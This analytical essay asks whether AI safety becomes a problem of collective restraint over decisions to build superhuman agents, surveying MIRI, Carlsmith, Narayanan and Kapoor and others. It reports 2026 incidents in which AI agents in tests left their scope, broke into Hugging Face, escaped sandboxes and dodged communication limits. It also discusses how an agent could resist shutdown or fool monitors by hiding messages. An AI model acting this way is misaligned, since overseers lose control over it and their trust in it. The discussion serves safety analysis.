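# Whether moving AI safety to build decisions turns alignment into a coordination problem

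## The question, and the argument behind it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the work is finding technical ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other researchers put more weight on laws, regulators, company boards and commercial incentives, since people and organisations decide what to build and how to use it. Their approach is difficult to apply to an AI system more capable than the people who oversee it, because institutions govern people. A regulator that can fine a company may have nothing to threaten a machine with, and a court may be unable to follow what the machine is doing.

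The usual answer is that if no institution can hold a superhuman AI agent in check once it exists, institutions must act before it exists. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that realistically, the time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who write about international relations, likewise argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the only chance to act is before the system reaches superintelligence. But several companies and states may be able to build such a system, and it helps little if only one of them abstains. So a problem that engineers hoped to solve in a laboratory starts to look like a problem of getting rivals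 to hold back together.

### The terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent failure of alignment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, classed the episode as misalignment.

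*Sociotechnical safety* means reducing the risks of AI through the people, organisations, laws and incentives around a system as well as through its design. For example, a company might give a senior safety officer the power to stop a launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, treats safety as something that depends on all of these factors and that good practice can improve but never solve. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) adds that a system can carry out its operator's wishes faithfully and still go against public values. Safety from extinction is also a common good, as Krueger (2023) told AI researchers in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, so a developer has too little reason to pay for it.

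A *superhuman agent* is an AI system that pursues goals on its own and outperforms humans at nearly all relevant tasks. It could run a company, handle the company's legal defence and carry out a hacking campaign better than any human team, without step-by-step instructions. Many authors call such a system, or a more extreme version of it, "superintelligence". A *build decision* is a decision to train such a system, deploy it inside the organisation that made it, or release it. For example, a board makes a build decision when it approves a large training run.

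*Collective restraint* means that several developers or states hold back from building a system that each could try to build. Two rival laboratories that both leave a planned training run unstarted are practising it on a small scale. They also face a *coordination problem*, in the broad sense of a situation in which a result that all prefer depends on each party trusting the others to do their part. Both laboratories might gladly wait a year for better safety tests, and each might start at once all the same because it expects the other to. (Game theorists use the term more narrowly, and separate races in which waiting can be a party's best move from races in which it never is.)

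### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Institutions have little hold on a superhuman agent after its creation.
2. They do have a hold on the humans who decide whether to create it.
3. One builder anywhere may be enough for catastrophe.
4. So safety requires every actor capable of building such an agent to hold back.
5. So safety is a matter of collective restraint, kept up for as long as the danger lasts.

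The argument starts with the loss of control after an AI is created. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that all familiar forms of governance assume that the two sides have roughly comparable minds. Legislators may not understand a central bank's reasoning, for example, but they can see whether inflation is on target, call its officials to testify, and have them replaced. Where one of these checks is weak, another can compensate, but they all depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI that far exceeded its overseers took the bank's place, the overseers would lose that ability, and the checks would weaken together. Rost reaches this conclusion under favorable assumptions, in which the AI holds a limited public office and at least tries to do its job.

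The prospects are worse with an AI that has its own goals. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a shutdown would defeat almost any aim it might have, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent one. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. *If Anyone Builds It* considers some defences that governments might strengthen in advance. If the law required every American DNA laboratory to screen its orders for dangerous sequences, a laboratory abroad might still fill such an order for a high enough price. And an AI clever enough to close every gap in the internet's security would almost surely be dangerous itself.

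Some people think this is far too pessimistic, because humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can still intervene. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their case, an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the economy ran without human labour, it would need access to weapons, and somebody could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reject all three points, arguing that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and keep backups of itself in many places.

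Much of that reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. A system far beyond humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, would be hard to switch off. The same doesn't follow for an agent only somewhat better than its overseers, or for one that improves slowly enough for them to adapt, and Rost doesn't specify the point at which the checks would fail. So the first step assumes that the gap in ability is wide and that it opens before institutions can respond.

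It also assumes that nobody has solved alignment. Rost asks what would make a superintelligent agent accept correction that it could resist. The agent might value accepting correction, but giving it that value is itself an alignment problem. Its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of capability. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligent agent he is asking about. He leaves open the possibility that an agent might reason its way to endorsing correction. Someone who knew how to build an agent that valued accepting correction would have much less reason to fear creating one.

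The claim that institutions can constrain builders is easier to believe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the most advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. States already ask the nuclear power and commercial aviation industries for detailed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second step assumes that builders and inspectors can recognise a dangerous system before it is finished. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this because recent models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and the tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

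A single reckless builder could endanger everyone only if the harm spread beyond the builder's own country and the rest of the world failed to contain it. The risk also depends on the number of builders. If ten developers each ran an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control of such an agent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and real risks would not be independent. Developers use similar methods, and the more likely they are to all succeed or all fail together, the closer the combined risk falls to that of a single developer.

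Getting from there to "every capable actor must hold back" requires ruling out the alternatives. A developer with a lead could slow down alone and use the lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but this gives it only as much time as its lead. A developer could also drop out of the race, but the danger from those who stay in would remain. Or one state could become strong enough to force the others to stop. Everyone would still be holding back, but more because of force than trust, so "coordination problem" would be a poor name for it. The fourth step covers both forced and voluntary restraint, but the conclusion about coordination follows only if no one can impose restraint on the others.

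The last step is that restraint has to last, because a party that doesn't build this year can still build later. The restraint has to survive changes of government and company leadership, and the parties need a way to check on one another. Within a country, the state can do much of this, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about that case. No body has that role between countries, though researchers have drafted a treaty meant to fill the gap.

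### Two kinds of sceptic

People use "scepticism about AI risk" to describe two different positions. Some sceptics doubt the danger. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. Researchers are divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

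The *institutional sceptic* accepts, perhaps more readily than most, that a superhuman agent would be dangerous, but doubts that laws or regulators could protect anyone from it. This position is easy to confuse with Mitchell's doubt about the danger itself, because people who hold either view may oppose the same bill. But different evidence would change their minds. A demonstration that AI systems seek power should trouble Mitchell, while the institutional sceptic would learn nothing new from it. The institutional sceptic should instead be troubled by a record of regulators stopping dangerous projects, which wouldn't address Mitchell's doubts. For this reason, Carlsmith sets aside those who doubt the danger and asks them only what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk.

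Institutional scepticism comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that institutions cannot control the agent once it exists, which the five-step argument takes as its first premise. The stronger form is that institutions also cannot stop humans from building it, and if that is right, the argument's conclusion helps no one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the weaker form but reject the stronger, since they want governments to act. This puts them surprisingly close to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote as a critic of the alarm. He gave the advice "don't build one" about an all-powerful doomsday computer.

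### Three points of decision

Swoboda and colleagues treat the choice to build or not build as a single checkpoint, but a company makes at least three separate decisions. It first decides whether to commit computing power and data to a training run that may last months. Once it has the system, it decides whether to deploy it internally, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model. Finally, it decides whether to release the system to the public.

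A rule that applies only at release does not constrain earlier decisions. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this matters, because the agents involved were running in a company's evaluation, not for a customer. Internal use can also speed up the development of later AI systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the work AI coding agents do in AI engineering may already be an early stage of AI improving AI.

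According to the argument, the safest time to stop is before training, when there is no agent to control. But that is also when people know least about the system, because nobody can test it yet. A regulator would have to rely on forecasts, which may be wrong if abilities are hard to predict. By release, the regulator can use test results, but the agent has already existed for a while.

### What "turns into" could mean

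There are three competing views of the argument. Some say that it answers the institutional sceptics, because institutions would have to control only people. Others say that it concedes the case for halting development, because anyone who thinks safety comes from not building AI agrees with those who want development to stop. Still others say that it replaces a technical problem with a political one that may be no easier, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) criticizes the safety literature for lacking a formal account of why coordination fails.

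Those who want a halt mostly welcome the argument's conclusion. *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls for a halt regardless of whose values an AI should serve. An article in the magazine Persuasion calls an international prohibition the only solution, because no technical one is in sight.

The phrase "alignment turns into a coordination problem" can mean that alignment is no longer needed, because if nobody ever builds a superhuman agent, there is none to align. Carlsmith mentions this as a possible stance for people pessimistic enough about alignment research to give up on advanced AI altogether. Krueger makes a weaker claim, that humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

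More commonly, it means that alignment is postponed until coordination has provided the time for it. In a statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group, says it wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It had some 68,000 signatories when *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) described it, and over 133,000 by Rost's count. For Carlsmith, too, the main point of restraint is to give alignment research time.

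Großmann objects that there will be no moment when alignment is solved, because human values are contested and change, partly under the influence of AI, and no general procedure can certify that a system will stay aligned in every situation. This counts against a single pause that lasts until the problem is solved. It counts less against Carlsmith's version, in which developers hold back at each new level of capability until they meet a standard.

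On the reading that alignment is no longer needed, restraint has to last as long as anyone is able to build. On the reading that alignment is only postponed, restraint can end, but alignment research has to continue in the meantime and somebody has to judge when it has got far enough. Even with a working method of alignment, coordination would still be needed to get every developer to use it because, as Krueger says, safety costs money and its benefits go to everyone.

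## The view that deciding not to build answers the sceptics

In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker imagines a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and advises against building it. His advice is useful even to people who share the alarm he criticises, because it applies before the machine exists, when humans still hold all the power and don't have to outwit it.

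### Five checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues found versions of this thought in popular articles and interviews and reconstructed them as a formal argument, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. Someone who makes it can grant that superintelligence is possible and that its goals may conflict with human values. The premises are:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after humanity had passed several distinct checkpoints.
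2. The checkpoints include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well along the way.

The checkpoints about resources, the economy and weapons come from a 2023 magazine article by Blake Richards and colleagues. They compared a superintelligence's dependence on people to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants, and concluded that it would want to keep people alive. The shutdown checkpoint comes from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk,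 though he worried mostly about people misusing it.

The argument needs only one working checkpoint, so a critic who shows that four of the five would fail has not refuted it if people really can choose whether to build. But the third premise does not establish the conclusion, because an opportunity to intervene does little good if people can't agree to take it. For example, a town might have five chances to reinforce its flood wall and vote against the funding each time.

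### The checkpoints after creation

Swoboda and colleagues place building before a superintelligence emerges and the other four checkpoints after it. They reject those four because they think each one underestimates what a superintelligence could do, given the sweeping definition they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under that definition, it would also be better than humans at persuasion and manipulation, the abilities it would need to get past a human gatekeeper.

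Even if the AI earned money on the financial markets, it would still need workers to run power stations, but it could pay them or, as Swoboda and colleagues add, win people over by impersonating humans. This dependence would give the workers leverage only if they knew whom they were working for and were willing to stop together. An engineer with a salary from an ordinary-looking company has no reason to strike. So the AI could become dangerous before the economy was fully automated. Richards and colleagues may still be right that it would keep people alive while it needed them, but that would only postpone the harm.

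Here too, the useful decision is about what to build. Richards and colleagues proposed that people do everything they can to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. The objection that an AI could hack its way to weapons doesn't fully answer this proposal, because an AI can't hack a weapon that doesn't exist.

A superintelligence could resist shutdown in other ways besides keeping backups of itself. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that it might embed itself so deeply in power grids and communications that turning it off would disrupt the whole of society, or that it might threaten to cause damage if anyone tried.

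Much of this difficulty can arise without scheming. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. If a hospital network has no workable substitute for its AI system, its managers may not dare to switch it off, even if they have the legal right to. Stopping one copy may also leave others running, or come after people have already acted on its output.

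Sienicki and Sienicki also list remedies, such as independent fallback systems, tested shutdown procedures and staff who still know how to do the work. These are good reasons to keep an off switch for ordinary AI systems. They are much less reassuring about an agent that plans better than its overseers and wants to stay on, because it would have a reason to undermine each of them.

That leaves the decision to build. Swoboda and colleagues call this more promising, but say it depends on people recognising a dangerous system beforehand and cooperating to stop everyone from making it.

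### Why developers need a reason to stop

Institutions matter here because refusing to build is often not in a developer's own interest. Krueger gives the example of a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. The developer collects all of the money, while other people bear almost all of the risk. Krueger says that he would want to turn the offer down, but that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. His prediction is plausible if enough developers accept, since a million independent gambles of this kind would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

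In economic terms, safety is a common good, and the corresponding risk is an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Governments often step in to correct such problems.

Krueger also argues that the danger is greatest when alignment is partly successful, which he calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is not worth deploying, because it doesn't do what its users ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, though it still makes mistakes and nobody understands how it works. Deploying it can then make a great deal of money, but there is still no good reason to trust it. Suppose, for illustration, that better alignment cuts the chance of disaster after deployment from 10 to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of deployment from 1 to 90 per cent. The overall risk then rises from 0.1 to 4.5 per cent.

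Competition also makes human oversight harder to maintain. Krueger observes that an organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system that had taken over the research could decide in milliseconds. A developer that kept people involved in these decisions would fall further behind as its systems got faster.

The strongest part of the case for institutions is that they would be dealing with a familiar kind of problem, much like pollution, and with familiar parties. Institutions can locate a company, fine it and prosecute its directors.

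If the temptation to deploy grows faster than the grounds for trust, a regulator that waits for a finished and useful product will face its strongest opposition at the worst time. Refusing before training would take less away from people because the product would have no customers yet, though it could still hurt those who had invested heavily in it.

### Two claims that sceptics run together

The claim that institutions are useless against superhuman agents can mean two things. The *control claim*, the weaker form of institutional scepticism, is that institutions cannot control a superhuman agent that already exists. The *risk claim* is that institutions cannot reduce the risk from such agents. The risk claim does not follow from the control claim, though it is easy to assume that it does. A fire brigade cannot put out a munitions store that has already exploded, but fire regulations can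 still make an explosion less likely.

A simple formula makes the gap visible. For a single possible agent over some fixed period,

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built).

The last term is the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds the agent. According to the control claim, institutions can't lower that term by acting on the agent afterwards. They may still be able to lower P(built), which doesn't require controlling a superhuman agent. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent once the agent exists, and laws cut the chance of anyone building it from 60 to 20 per cent, the total risk falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

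The formula makes the view look slightly stronger than it is, because P(built) depends on the period chosen. A law that delays the agent by ten years might cut P(built) sharply for this decade but hardly at all for the century. The benefit would then depend mostly on whether anyone used the ten years to make the agent safer.

So the reply at least blocks the inference from the control claim to the risk claim. To defend the risk claim, a sceptic has to add that institutions can't stop people from building, which is the stronger form of institutional scepticism. That may well be true, but it is a claim about governments and companies, so evidence about how clever a machine could become doesn't settle it. The sceptic would have to show, for instance, that inspectors miss training runs or that states ignore their agreements when a rival pulls ahead.

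The reply assumes the control claim, so it does not rebut it. If one developer breaks the rule and succeeds, the institutions can do nothing more. A sceptic who meant only the control claim can accept everything said so far without changing her mind, and can fairly point out that "don't build it" is sound advice about any hazard. But she can't use the control claim to dismiss laws about training.

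### Whether institutions lose their hold at all

Some people reject the control claim, or at least doubt that it describes any AI system worth planning for. The best known are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In the future they consider most likely, people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing share of people's work.

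Their reason is that a lot has to happen before a capable AI system changes the world. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the effects to arrive over decades, because so much has to go right before a business can get anything useful out of AI. Institutions would have that long to learn from mistakes and adapt.

This leads them to oppose the kind of rule that Pinker's advice suggests. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they argue for making society better at withstanding harm, which they call resilience, rather than placing extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes their account of extraordinary interventions, in which governments restrict people because of harms they anticipate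 but have not yet seen, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. A ban on building superhuman agents has to rest on anticipated harm, since by the time anyone could demonstrate the harm it would be too late. So the disagreement depends on whether society could recover from the first serious failure. Waiting for evidence is sensible only if it could, since otherwise there would be no second attempt.

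Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends heavily on what they assume about AI's capability. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary of their essay, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they don't claim that their division of labour between people and AI would apply to it. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, disputes this assumption. It denies that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could make AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. Neither side expects a compromise, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground is hard to find.

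But the best reply to them may come from Narayanan himself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference, he said that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He went into more detail in a note that September, responding to a chart of how much of its own AI research Anthropic had automated, on which the highest level of automation still stood at zero. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every well-specified task, and he is glad of this because it lets them keep control. He thinks this could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people. He calls such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or limits on computing power.

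A rule against closing that loop would govern a build decision, since it would restrict what a developer does with AI inside its own laboratory. So Narayanan and the people who want to keep anyone from building superhuman agents agree on more than you would guess from their slogans. They disagree about how likely the discontinuity is and how much to prohibit in the meantime.

Some AI safety researchers make a different case for institutions. They expect the technology to spread once it exists, whatever anyone does, so the work of keeping people safe will never end. Their main example is nuclear weapons. Engineers have largely solved the technical problem of making the weapons go off only when their owners want them to, yet the world remains in danger because of what the owners might want. On this view, governments need technical expertise, companies need to be more open about what they are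 doing, and everyone needs better plans for disasters. Relatedly, Krueger doubts that existing laws and norms would be enough if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter, because many people would exploit flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit today.

The example is persuasive about people misusing AI that works as intended. It is less persuasive about an agent with aims of its own, because such an agent could study its inspectors, which a warhead can't do. The example also raises a problem for anyone relying on restraint. If powerful AI will spread regardless, deciding not to build it can only delay the spread, and people will then have to depend on the institutions that operate afterwards.

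*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, because it accepts that capable agents may deceive their makers and still proposes to govern them. A monitoring program reads the agents' action logs and messages and compares them with a public list of forbidden acts. A second program punishes violations by moving the agent from "active" to "warning", "fined" or "suspended", with fewer powers in each state. Good behaviour can restore the agent's standing.

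The idea behind it comes from economics. If an agent can gain at most Δu by breaking a rule and the penalty is S, breaking the rule is worth at most Δu − S. So if S is greater than Δu, the agent does best to comply, whatever it privately wants. Pierucci and colleagues think this is also easier to check than the agents' minds. Looking for dangerous interactions in a group of 100 agents means examining 4,950 pairs, while inspectors need to verify the rules only once and then keep track of 100 agents.

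All of this depends on being able to catch and punish the agent. If the monitor catches a violation only with probability p, the expected penalty is p × S, so compliance requires p × S to exceed the gain from the violation, Δu. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the monitor has to catch more than one violation in five. A more capable agent can lower p, for example by hiding messages in innocent-looking text, which Pierucci and colleagues themselves describe as a way around standard monitors. It can also look for a violation that disables the monitor or the program that imposes penalties, so that the penalty is never applied. Using suspension as the penalty also requires that somebody be able to suspend the agent, which brings back the shutdown problem.

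Pierucci and colleagues also concede that AI agents may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that make human laws easier to enforce, so compliance would depend entirely on formal penalties. They have so far tested the scheme on AI agents that might collude in simulated markets, where the experimenters could stop the experiment at any time.

Institutions have kept pace with new technology before, in aviation and nuclear energy among other industries, but that history isn't enough to show that they will keep pace with AI or control it. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the capability of AI systems with the capacity of people and institutions to control them. Institutions can improve every year and still fall behind if capability grows faster. Even if they keep pace, they may have started with too little control. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a unit for measuring either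 quantity, so the comparison can't predict when control would fail.

These defences of institutions are convincing for agents that their overseers can monitor and stop. That covers a lot of AI, probably including most of what companies will sell over the next few years, so the general claim that institutions can't control AI agents is wrong. The control claim was about agents that greatly outperform their overseers, and for those it still looks right. Nobody knows how far an agent can outperform its overseers before institutions can no longer control it.

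### The test incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 bear on when a decision not to build has to be made. The Hugging Face break-in was the largest of several cases in which AI agents reached external computer systems during tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not name. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe cases that came to light later, in which some OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. By early September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents got out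 of their sandboxes, the sealed software environments meant to contain them. The article criticises the word "rogue" because it makes the agents sound human and hides other problems.

Many plans for regulating AI assume that a developer trains a system, tests it somewhere safe, and then decides whether to release it. In these cases the testing environment was not safe, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Applying the rule at the start of testing would help, but developers find out what an agent can do by running it, usually with tools. If running it is already dangerous, the decision to train it is the last one made before the danger begins.

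For the agents of 2026, this conclusion is too strong. Their developers could build better sandboxes and, if those held, go on testing before release much as planned. The damage was also limited. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face said that the attackers had stolen cloud and other internal credentials, but that it had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. AI helped the company detect the intrusion and later reconstruct it, although the first models it asked refused because their safety rules blocked work on malicious software. So an ordinary company noticed that a group of AI agents had broken into its systems and worked out what they had done, which is some evidence for the view that institutions can cope.

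How far this applies to a superhuman agent depends on why the tests failed. Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, report that the AI safety community mostly sees the incidents as a crisis for alignment, which it expects to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If the main cause was careless isolation, better isolation may still work for a while. But a superhuman agent would be better at finding flaws in its sandbox than the people who built the sandbox. The more capable the planned system, the less its developer can count on testing it safely after training, and the more important the decision to train it becomes. A regulator would then have to forecast the planned agent's behaviour partly from what its predecessors did in incidents like these.

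## The view that it concedes the case for halting development

If a developer cannot safely test a superhuman agent after training it, someone has to decide whether to train it without knowing how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only defensible decision is not to train it, and that every developer and state has to make the same decision. On their view, anyone who says that safety depends on the decision to build has already accepted most of the case for a *halt*, a stop to development beyond a set level, with no fixed date or test for resuming.

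### Why the answer would be no

If nobody can control a superhuman agent once it exists, and a failure could kill everyone, nobody should build one without first showing that it would be safe. Nobody can show this, so nobody should build one. The builder has the burden of proof, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has defended at length the claim that nobody can show this. MIRI's *The Problem* explains that developers don't write goals into an AI. They run a learning algorithm that adjusts a very large network until its outputs score well, and the scores measure only behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. The taste was a good guide to nutrition until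 people invented junk food. An AI trained to please its evaluators could likewise end up with a goal that matched their approval during training but diverges from it later.

MIRI doesn't think tests can settle whether an AI is safe, because one with harmful goals could behave well until it had a chance to take over. A theory about aligning superintelligence would therefore get its first real test when failure was already fatal. Engineers usually make new technology work by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that here. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

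It calls for a worldwide ban, but its top priority is an "off switch" that would make a ban possible. Governments would identify the relevant developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who gives the order to stop. A government that opposed a ban might still want the off switch for lesser accidents, such as AI systems clogging the internet.

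If Anyone Builds It adds a political argument for keeping the demand simple. Governments can agree that nobody should rush ahead now without settling whether humanity should ever build a superintelligence. A ban could attract people who want to wait ten years as well as people who want to wait forever. They would only have to face their disagreement when somebody proposed lifting the ban.

### The thesis as a safety case

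Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, rewrote the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the form that engineers use for safety cases. They were developing a way to check whether decision-makers understand what they are approving, and wanted to try it on a question with extreme stakes and little direct evidence. In their sketch, the top claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it causes a catastrophe for civilisation. Four claims support it:

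- **Reachable:** current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- **Unaligned:** the goals of a system trained in this way are not compatible with human survival.
- **Overpowers:** a misaligned superintelligence would defeat human oversight.
- **Irreversible:** the first lethal failure is final, and no usable warning comes before it.

All four have to be true, so doubts about them compound. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each, given the others, should be about 66 per cent confident of the top claim. But the case for a halt doesn't require near-certainty. Even someone who is 50 per cent confident of each should put the chance of catastrophe at about 6 per cent, far more than regulators accept from an airliner or a nuclear plant.

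The argument depends most on the claim that the system would be unaligned. If superintelligence is reachable, would overpower people and would leave no second chance, safety research can do little to change that, but it might change whether the system is aligned. The claim is about current techniques, so it may not apply to a system trained differently. Barrett and colleagues point out that other training methods fall outside the book's scope and that some of the evidence comes from simple systems. In one well-known experiment, a video-game agent meant to collect a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. Whether such results apply to large language models is contested.

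The top claim doesn't justify a policy without further argument. A government that signs a treaty to stop AI development has to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it must sign now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for both points far less fully than for the danger itself. They also suspect its defenders would struggle to answer every serious objection.

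That isn't much comfort to anyone who wants to continue development, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. On the book's assumptions, continuing when it should have halted may lead a government to cause human extinction. If it halts wrongly, it loses economic and medical benefits and may fall behind states that refuse to sign the treaty, but it can withdraw later.

For systems with no precedent, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. MIRI would object that nobody can predict the point of no return, so a developer that learns by small steps may still pass it. The strength of this objection depends on how much warning there would be, which is one of the points the book's defenders and critics disagree about.

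### The missing premise

Pilots can do very little once they have flown into a severe enough storm, so the passengers' safety depends on whether they take off in the first place. This would justify grounding aircraft permanently only if the storm never cleared, or if nobody could ever tell whether it had.

The argument for a halt has the same gap. Even if the build decision is the main protection against superhuman agents, it doesn't follow that the decision should be not to build. That conclusion also requires the premise that no achievable conditions would make building safe.

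How long a halt should last depends on what "achievable" means. If present methods can't make a superhuman agent safe, developers shouldn't build one with them. If no method will be ready for several generations, the halt has to last that long. A permanent halt is justified only if no method will ever be good enough.

MIRI doesn't make that last claim. It expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, and it wants a halt at least until there is scientific consensus that building superintelligence wouldn't destroy humanity. But it thinks the work could easily take multiple generations of researchers. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment.

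MIRI has better evidence about present methods than about the next few decades. It has studied the problem for twenty years and thinks the field is nowhere near a solution, but for most of that time the field was small and had only weak systems to study. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because few people can recognise a safe proposal and many would have reasons to oversell an unsafe one. This is a serious worry about how people would run the research, and running it differently could still address it.

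Anyone who appeals to build decisions does have to concede that someone must be able to block development and enforce that decision. It makes little sense to rely on restraint as the main protection while opposing the means of restraining anyone, so a person who takes the argument seriously should probably support something like MIRI's off switch, though having one doesn't commit anyone to a permanent halt. Carlsmith, who is much more hopeful about alignment than MIRI, calls creating this ability to stop "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong.

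### Restraint with conditions

Carlsmith's alternative is *conditional restraint*, a rule that each step of development must wait until stated safety conditions are met. He models it on responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company says in advance what safeguards it needs at each level of capability. Developers would have a realistic way to meet the conditions and get permission to continue.

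He prefers this to a plain stop for practical reasons. He doubts that a ban could last for decades, because many actors might build dangerous AI, governments change, and research on algorithms is hard to monitor. If a ban collapsed after five years in which nobody had worked on real AI systems or agreed on safety standards, the race would resume and the delay would have achieved little. States may also be more willing to sign an agreement that eventually lets them have the benefits of AI. He grants that a plain stop is simpler and could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

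Enhancing human intelligence doesn't avoid the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the work. Those people would probably have to experiment on AI systems at some point, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow it.

The difference between conditional restraint and a halt depends almost entirely on the conditions. Development stops if no developer can meet them, and if they are lax, the rule permits what would have happened anyway. Carlsmith would let the standards change with circumstances, for example when unapproved projects are catching up. This is sensible when some projects are escaping the rule, but it gives every developer an argument for an exception, because there is nearly always a rival who might be catching up.

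There may also be a technical reason not to halt development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an argument, popular with those who want to race, that alignment research depends on having more capable AI, because researchers can study such systems directly and the systems can do some of the research themselves. If that is right, a complete halt could delay the knowledge that would allow it to end.

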